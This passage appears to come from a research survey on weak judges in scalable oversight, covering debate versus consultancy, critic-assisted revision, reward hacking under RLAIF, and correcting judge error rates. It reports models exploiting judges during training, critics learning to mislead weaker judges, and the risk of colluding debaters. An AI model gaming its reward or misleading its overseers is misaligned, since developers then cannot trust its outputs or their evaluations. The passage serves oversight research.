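| Programs | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programs | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
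| Programs | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate scored 14 to 16 points above consultancy for the first three pairs. For the other two, the test detected no difference, though it could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge, and it lowered the smaller one's score by almost 6 points.

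About half of the larger Qwen pair's gain came from a weak baseline. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the model's defence of its answer and to work through a test of its own. When the researchers removed those instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 while the debate score barely moved, so the gain shrank from 14 points to 7.3. The sceptical prompt seems to have encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one debate, the judge rejected a correct program for a bug that the previous line of code prevents, although both stronger models had agreed the program was right. The researchers did not repeat the puzzle tests with a simpler prompt, so those gains could also be too high.

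A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 rewards a judge for splitting its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, so debate could score higher just because its verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues replied with balanced accuracy, which does not have this problem, and the result held. Debate's advantage was 14.3, 14.0 and 13.1 points for the first three pairs, and 1.1 and −0.7 for the others.

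### Fewer wrong answers accepted

The table shows false acceptances and then false rejections, each as a percentage of all answers.

| Stronger model, judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
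| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

For the pairs it helped, debate cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy and hardly changed false rejections. On the puzzles, a model's explanation of its rule helped the judge recognise right answers, but it also made wrong ones look convincing. The critic counteracted the second effect. Reducing false acceptances matters most when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because each false acceptance rewards bad work.

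The measured effect of debate on Claude Opus 4.5 depends on the baseline. When the model saw only the answer, it rejected many correct grids that it could not work out itself. Compared with that baseline, debate removed almost all of the false rejections but slightly increased false acceptances.

Judges still accepted many wrong answers. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge accepted a third of these wrong programs after a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong grids.

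Some of these errors began with the critic. In four of the five pairs, it agreed with wrong answers far more often than it objected to right ones. False objections made up less than 2% of its assessments on puzzles and 3% to 11% on programs. The researchers suggest that a made-up puzzle rule is hard to defend because it has to fit several examples, while a faulty program trace can look convincing to a judge that cannot run the code. In one case, the critic skipped a step when tracing a correct program and concluded that the program failed. When the other model pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its trace.

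### Whether the judge checks the critique

The researchers conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge alone at classifying answers as right or wrong, and the judge tests the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The first condition requires more than a critic that is better at checking answers than at producing them. In every pair, including the two that failed, the stronger model was better at checking answers (76–91% accuracy) than at producing them (60–74% solved). In the two failed pairs, the critic was no better at checking than the judge, so its critiques could add little to the judge's verdict.

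A review of transcripts by Claude Opus supports the second condition. Opus recorded whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the code or building a test. Among correct verdicts, judges in the three successful pairs had done so 78–100% of the time, with or without a critic. With a critic, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 61–67% to 25–53% for the smallest Qwen judge.

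This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the first condition because nobody checked the reviewing model's decisions and the rates leave out wrong verdicts. The gpt-oss judge's score also stayed the same when its rate of checking fell sharply, so visible checking may contribute little to accuracy. A judge can do a lot of work and still test the wrong thing. On the puzzles, the reviewing model classified at least 89% of false acceptances as cases where the judge had adopted the proposed rule and checked the answer against it without testing whether the rule was right.

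Comparing the judges with the critic alone raises more doubt about how much the judges added. The critic's published error rates are enough to calculate the macro-F1 it would have scored if its own opinion had been the verdict.

| Stronger model, judge | Judge with answer only | Critic's opinion as verdict | Judge after full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
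| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Where debate helped, the judge ended up within about 3 points of the critic, so copying the critic would have worked about as well. The later post supports this reading. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, and the other judges tested showed the same drop. Some of the drop is probably because the cases the critic gets wrong are harder, but Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping".

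Copying the critic is a good policy if the critic is honest and competent, as it was meant to be here. The critic was told that it would win by assessing the answer correctly, and it had no reason to mislead the judge. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said that this was less a debate than a grader with extra scaffolding, and that scalable oversight needs tests with debaters who are trying to win. The judge is needed when the critic is wrong or dishonest, and these judges did poorly when the critic was wrong.

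### How far five pairs can support a rule

With five pairs, a measure unrelated to the outcome would rank all three successes above both failures one time in ten. The researchers compared several measures before settling on the critic's advantage over the judge, so the chance of finding one that fits by luck is higher. In every pair, the two conditions were also either both met or both unmet, so it is impossible to tell whether both are necessary. The paper calls its rule a hypothesis for these reasons.

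The best further evidence comes from a test in which the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that was also the critic. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3, or to a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler prompt. The score after a debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 with either judge and either prompt. The rule predicts this, since a better judge has less to learn from the same critic.

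The mathematics results in the later post are mixed. The original paper had left out mathematics because models often reached the right final answer by invalid reasoning, so a critic could expose a real error in an answer that the key marked correct. The post adds three pairs tested on olympiad problems, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. One of those two was the gpt-oss pair, which had failed on programs. But its judge scored 0.750 with the answer alone and 0.746 after a debate, so debate only avoided the harm that consultancy did. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's score rose from 0.641 with the answer alone to 0.709 with a critique.

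The choice of tasks may also have favored debate. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The researchers blamed ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and left the set out of the main study. An automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks. Their explanation is reasonable, since several programs marked wrong were correct. But dropping a dataset after a bad result makes debate look better than it would have if the datasets had been fixed in advance.

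The paper recommends testing the first condition directly by comparing the critic's assessments with the judge's on a small sample of answers with trusted labels. The same sample would show whether the judge improves on the critic's opinion.

### Rebuttals and stronger critiques

For the three pairs that debate helped, verdicts after the full debate matched those after the first critique on 94–99% of answers, so the rebuttals added almost nothing but cost. With Claude Opus, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle, while stopping after the first critique cost $0.76. Rebuttals led the smallest Qwen judge to change 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its score did not improve. The paper limits this finding to verdicts on debates between untrained debaters, because later speeches could still be useful in training.

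Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate as a training method, tested whether a better critique would help more than an ordinary one. Its 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of every answer and 20 rebuttals of every critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6 35B in the main tests, judged whether each answer was correct by replying "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" was the answer's score.

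Best-of-n selection draws n answers at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom among N, its chance of selection is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and ten draws, the top answer has an 18% chance of being drawn, compared with 2% for a single draw. Critiques are ranked in the opposite order, because a strong critique leaves the answer with a low score. The researchers averaged each answer's score over the critiques that this method would select, then used the averages to choose among the answers. They measured how often the chosen answer was correct, which differs from the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

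Selecting answers to the programming problems by the judge's score alone raised their scores but lowered their accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique prevented this drop in accuracy and also helped on the proofs. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques gave no detectable further gain on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. There were few questions, and the estimates get noisier as selection gets stricter, so a modest benefit from better critiques may have been missed.

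On five of the ten programming problems, the stronger critiques helped because they included a numerical counterexample and the weaker ones didn't. One task was to compute the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star with N arms, each M points long, starting from the centre. The program used the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1). A weak critique checked N = 2 and M = 1, but a miscalculation led it to confirm the formula's answer of 6. It still claimed that the formula must fail somewhere, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique used the same values but gave 4 as the right answer, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

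The formula does fail on that input, but the right answer is 5. The first step reaches one tip and the second returns to the centre. From there the walk needs T further steps on average to reach the other tip, where T = 1 + ½(1 + T), so T = 3. The judge had to answer in one word and could not write out this calculation. It reached the right verdict from a counterexample with wrong arithmetic, so a false one might have persuaded it just as easily.

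On another problem, even the strongest critique described a plausible weakness in the search method but contained no input that exposed it. The method gave the right output on every example in the critique. Critics in this study could not reason privately before writing, so they sometimes listed several false flaws before reaching a real one. Arcadia Alignment notes that this made the judge suspicious of the real flaw too.

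### Weak critics of stronger models

All these methods end with a verdict from the weaker model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weaker model instead comments on the stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises it, so no verdict is needed. A comment such as "check the boundary case" can help even if the weaker model can't solve the problem or tell whether the answer is right.

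They tested this on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) and 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The critic had 3.8 billion parameters and the stronger model 14 billion, except on AIME, where the critic had 1.7 billion and the stronger model 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt and the percentage answered correctly in at least one of 16 attempts.

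| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, revised after critique | Any of 16, alone | Any of 16, revised after critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

Scores rose throughout, but the critiques may explain only part of the gain. Revision gave the model a second attempt, and Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique. When Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested feedback from blind and informed judges, small models met slightly more of the IFEval requirements after simply being told to revise. Jin and colleagues also reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With these critiques, the 16-attempt score on IFEval was still 88.0, about 10 points higher than without revision. The score on GPQA was 83.3, slightly lower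 than without revision, so the quality of the critique mattered more on GPQA.

The 16-attempt scores are weak evidence that anyone could use the answers. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. A critique that only made the model change its answer more often would raise this score. Someone also has to pick the correct answer out of the 16, which is the judging problem the method was supposed to avoid. With one attempt, the gain was 1.5 points on GPQA and two problems on AIME.

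Jin and colleagues also trained stronger models to answer as they would after a helpful critique, without needing to see one. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On a separate set of GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. To choose the training examples, the researchers kept only critiques that led to a correct revised answer. This requires trusted labels, which are missing for the tasks where a weak supervisor would most need the method.

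## How the judge's errors grow when a model is trained on its verdicts

Jin and colleagues used trusted labels to choose their training examples. Where no such labels exist, developers can use reinforcement learning with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Wrong answers that the judge passes are rewarded just as correct ones are, so they become more common. The judge's error rate can therefore be far higher after training than it was when measured beforehand. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to earn high scores without doing the task better.

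### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers, 10% of answers with an obvious mistake and 95% of answers with a mistake it can't see. These three rates never change, but the model's answers do:

| | Before training | Midway | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Answers with an obvious mistake | 30% | 10% | 5% |
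| Answers with a hidden mistake | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Share of all answers passed (the reward) | 61% | 76% | 83% |
| Share of wrong answers passed | 31% | 67% | 87% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.49 | 0.14 | −0.09 |

At first, the model gets more reward by replacing obvious mistakes with correct answers, so accuracy rises with the reward. Once few obvious mistakes are left, it gets more reward by replacing correct answers with hidden mistakes, because the judge passes 95% of hidden mistakes and only 80% of correct answers. The reward would be highest, at 95%, if every answer were a hidden mistake. The Matthews coefficient, which measures the correlation between verdict and truth, is already falling while accuracy is still rising.

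In general, if A is the model's accuracy, f the judge's false acceptance rate and g its false rejection rate, the share of answers that pass is A(1 − g) + (1 − A)f. Subtracting A gives the amount by which the judge overstates the model's accuracy:

(1 − A)f − Ag

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses this formula to show that the overstatement cannot exceed 1 − A, so a model that is wrong more often can exploit its judge more.

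Zhou trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts on school mathematics problems, while suppressing its written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. On a subset of the problems, the untrained judge passed 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterward. When the models could reason in writing and started out 76–88% accurate, the pass rate overstated accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. Training on true answers instead of verdicts did not inflate the pass rate.

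The judge in this experiment was as capable as the model it judged, so reward hacking does not require a capability gap. Larger judges and judges from other families also accepted more wrong answers after training than before. Making the judge commit to its own answer before judging cut false acceptances from 72% to 1%. A judge that compares answers with its own accepts a wrong one only when it makes the same mistake, and this judge failed only about 7% of the problems when it could reason. The protection would be weaker for a judge that often can't solve the problem.

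### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this decline when the judge is weaker. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on another model's verdicts.) They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

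In the baseline, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic first wrote a critique of the solution, and the judge read both. One model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role, and learned from both. The model could reason privately before writing in either role. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model for matching them.

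The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 minus that fraction, so any gain for the critic was an equal loss for the solver. For example, if six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

This split gives the critic no reward for agreeing with a correct solution. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and to put truth ahead of winning. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. A critic instructed only to present the strongest case against the solution learned the same behaviour, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

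Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews coefficient during training. The average reward alone is ambiguous, because it rises both when solutions improve and when the judge becomes easier to fool. The coefficient also accounts for both false acceptances, which benefit a solver, and false rejections, which benefit a critic. However, it also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. For a judge that correctly judges 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, it would fall from 0.58 to 0.55 as the solver's accuracy rose from 65% to 73%, so only larger falls suggest hacking.

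In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined. One exploit appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off after about 40% of training instead of falling.

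| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Peak accuracy was 2.11 points above the baseline's peak in the debate run and 4.67 points above it in the run trained on true answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% (2.11 / 4.67) of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of true answers. All three peaks were well above the judge's own 66.7%, so training on a weaker judge's verdicts still produced a model more accurate than the judge.

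The 45% figure is imprecise because it depends on a single run with true answers. If that run's real peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 75.85%, the same improvement would be about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one question as independent. The baseline and debate also differed in their number of runs (three and four), word limits and instructions.

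The stability after the peak matters more in practice. Finding the peak requires trusted labels, and a developer with enough of them could train on them directly. Without labels, the developer can't tell when to stop, and the baseline model gets worse if training continues too long. Debate reduces this risk but takes longer, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

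### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a rebuttal from the solver, hacking was faster than with the ordinary judge. The Matthews coefficient fell most without a critic, less with one, and least when the solver could also rebut the critique. Accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and a critic.

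In preliminary runs, the rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge. Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals hardly changed verdicts, but they limited that finding to debaters that had not trained against each other. Training gives the critic time to learn how to mislead the judge, so the solver's reply has more to correct. The debates were poor. False critiques easily swayed the weakened judge when the solver could not reply, and the solver's replies also relied partly on persuasion.

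With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's coefficient started lower than the ordinary judge's with only a critic, but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. If so, a judge with a poor but stable record could be a better source of reward than one that starts well and deteriorates, although a low starting level slows learning.

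The solver was also instructed to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but recovered during training to a similar peak, with or without a critic. This is a mild test, because training may override an instruction more easily than a goal the model has learned.

Two other changes made things worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of judging one, hacking emerged faster than in the baseline. When the solver had to present its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner.

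### When the critic learns to fool the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The final experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a debate without such restrictions will lead to judge hacking by default. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

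Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy collapsed without the limits. They attribute the critic's advantage to moving second, since it can adapt its attack to a finished solution while the solver has to prepare for any attack. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. But the same model learned both roles in these experiments, so discarding the critic's text does not remove what the model learned by writing it. They also note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, so it would fail if the models were already colluding.

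Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a similar design with a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters and a weaker Llama judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout, and with the weak judge it rose more under debate than under consultancy. But in the longer debates, the weak judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because the critic learned to get it to reject correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with a judge as capable as the debaters. These were single runs, and Wells and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

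The solver's accuracy can rise even when the judge rejects most correct solutions, because training compares several answers to the same question. If the judge passes 10% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones, correct answers still receive a higher reward on average. The solver stops learning from the reward only when the two rates are equal, and it learns to favor wrong answers if they pass more often than correct ones.

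The researchers explain the critic's behaviour differently. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 model had nearly mastered its mathematics problems before training, and that the judge could already assess most solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left both solver and critic room to improve. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word.

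The second explanation can't account for the whole difference, because the critic in the Gemini experiments had the same incentive and also spoke last when there was no rebuttal. The word limits may explain some of it, since the Gemini critic came to dominate without them. Nobody has yet tested both sets of models and problems under the same limits.

Studies also disagree on whether the critic needs to be trained. Arcadia Alignment found no detectable benefit from selecting stronger critiques, but selecting among ready-made answers cannot reproduce habits that a model learns on one question and applies to others. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. They conclude that joint training is essential, although the critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training.

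When only the critic was trained, with true answers, it learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. But it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict, which limited how much its knowledge helped. It may have learned this slowly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed them.

### What sets the pace of the decline

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. This may be because the gap between the two determines how quickly the hacking develops, or because a poor judge is easy to exploit regardless of which model is being trained. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared these explanations in 12 pairings of a model and a frozen judge on school mathematics problems. The models had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between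 0.6 and 8 billion.

Wang measured how far the judge's false acceptance rate had moved from its starting value towards 100%. At 0% the rate is unchanged, and at 100% the judge accepts every wrong answer. The pace is the number of training steps before this measure reaches 30%, and the depth is its average over steps 101 to 150. The table shows seven of the pairings.

| Model in training | Judge | Steps to 30% | Depth | Answers passed, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
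|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 98% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 82% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 37% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 67% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 7B | 17 | 85% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 23 | 65% | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 45 | 41% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

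No pairing raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points at any stage. Training the 1.5B model on true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so its weaker results with judges were due to their verdicts. The 0.5B model gained no detectable accuracy even from true answers, so the judge doesn't explain its failure to improve. However, its accuracy fell sharply only when it was trained on judges' verdicts.

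One comparison chosen in advance counts against the gap explanation, which says that a larger size advantage protects the judge. The 3B judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model, while the 7B judge had 4.9 times as many as the 1.5B model. The 3B judge should therefore have resisted wrong answers for at least as long as the 7B judge. But it was halfway to passing every wrong answer after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge.

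The judge's initial skill predicted the depth of the decline better than the gap did. Wang measured skill as the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The rank correlation with depth was −0.69 for skill, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14, and −0.30 for the gap, with an interval that included zero. But 12 pairings that share models and judges are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Neither skill nor the gap clearly predicted the pace of the decline.

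A judge's size is only a rough guide to its skill. Larger judges were more robust within each family, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families ranged from 37% to 85% in depth. Most of the judges were also larger than the model they judged. The one smaller judge showed no sign of a gap effect, but it solved about as many problems as the model in training and came from another family. The experiment therefore hardly tests the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the judge is clearly less capable than the model it supervises.

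### Judges that reason before they answer

Reasoning judges did much better than others when Lee and colleagues swapped the reference answers. It is harder to tell whether they also provide better rewards for training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general requests, which have no answer key. They used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, and then trained other models using the small judges' scores as rewards.

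Most of the models trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually earned close to the maximum from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

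Despite this apparent success, the reasoning judges had not prevented reward hacking. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models, and in all of them the high score came from exploiting the judge rather than from a good answer. The exploit also fooled gpt-oss-120b, the judge that was supposed to detect such hacking, even after several changes to its instructions. It worked on GPT-4.1 too, which judged this 8-billion-parameter model better than Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

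The reasoning judges had learned partly by imitating the written reasoning of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and this seems to have mattered. Judges that learned to reason without those examples agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as often, but models trained on their scores showed the usual decline. Imitation may have passed on the larger model's weaknesses along with its standards, so that an exploit that worked on a judge also worked on gpt-oss-120b. Training with judges that reasoned at greater length also led to higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but those scores may reflect the same shared weaknesses.

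Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite ranking in creative writing. They trained smaller judges to match the preferences of a 32-billion-parameter judge, their standard, which was trained on readers' votes. Reasoning judges matched it more often than direct judges, which answer without reasoning first, at every size. But when the judges trained other models, direct judges led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points. After the peak, ratings fell by an average of 60 points with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges.

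More training could also make a judge a worse source of reward. One reasoning judge agreed with the standard 79.2% of the time partway through its training and 82.3% at the end, but the model trained on the earlier version's verdicts wrote better. Using a larger judge generally helped, even when the smaller one was already bigger than the model being trained.

In both studies, the judges that seemed better were the same kind as the model used as the standard. Liu and colleagues used a reasoning model as the standard, while Raychev and colleagues, in the creative-writing study, used one that answered directly. Raychev and colleagues say that preferences shared by the judges and the standard may explain part of their result. They asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the story from the model trained with a direct judge in 42 of them, too close to half to settle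 the matter. They also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. Neither study had true answers to check against, and a judge's agreement with a fixed standard did not reliably predict whether it would train the better model.

### Which errors spread to new questions

A wrong verdict in training does more damage if it changes the model's behaviour on other questions. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the reward from the judge carried over to new problems more fully than the reward for true answers. They suggest that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

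In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced individual errors made by judges. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", using judges that were mostly slightly larger than the models. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The effect of a false acceptance was mostly limited to the question where it occurred. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

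False rejections spread much further when they were concentrated on one kind of question. One strict judge rejected 11 of a Llama model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, the model refused 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly, although none of them had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so training hadn't erased most of the answers.

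To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, using a more lenient grader. The model refused to answer 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The problem didn't show up in the model's overall accuracy or refusal rate. A majority vote of five judges didn't help either, because the judges rejected the same answers.

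Even when the verdicts came from the answer key or a much stronger judge, training corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions. Yue and Vance therefore tried a reward with no judge, based on the answer that most of the model's samples from before training agreed on. It worked about as well as the answer key on average, and the model kept about nine in ten of the capitals. But this reward cannot correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

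## Estimating a judge's error rate and correcting for it

A developer may use a judge only to measure how often a model is right, without training the model on the verdicts. The judge's errors then distort the measurement but leave the model's answers unchanged. The developer can correct the measurement if they know how often the judge errs.

### From pass rate to accuracy

The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it fails. The developer estimates both by running the judge on a small set of answers with trusted labels. If the judge passes 95 of 100 correct answers and fails 60 of 100 wrong ones, its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.60.

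If θ is the model's true accuracy,

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it for model judges.

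Suppose the judge above passes 80% of a model's answers. The formula gives an estimated accuracy of 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. At that accuracy, 727 out of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 of the 273 wrong answers, for a total of 800.

This judge overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 89% of the time and understates it above that point. It also makes models look more alike than they are. A 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 5.5-point difference in pass rate, because the judge multiplies every difference by 0.55, the factor in the denominator.

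### Why the correction is imprecise for a weak judge

The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one at chance. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimated rates. If the judge has graded *n* answers, and the trusted labels cover *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[P(1 − P)/n + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

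where P is the pass rate, s₁ the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity. The table applies this formula to a model with a true accuracy of 73%, with 100 trusted labels of each kind and an unlimited number of verdicts.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Denominator | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | ±4 points |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | ±7 points |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | ±16 points |
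| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | ±35 points |

Kumar and colleagues' judges had denominators of only 0.13 to 0.17 without the source and 0.55 to 0.59 with it.

The developer could also ignore the judge and use the labels directly. The share of correct answers in a random sample of 200 estimates this model's accuracy to within about 6 points, which is better than three of the four judges in the table. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected verdicts are more precise than the labels alone. For the correction to be more precise, a judge that is equally good at passing correct answers and failing wrong ones must get at least 85% of each right, even in the most favourable case, where the model is right half the time.

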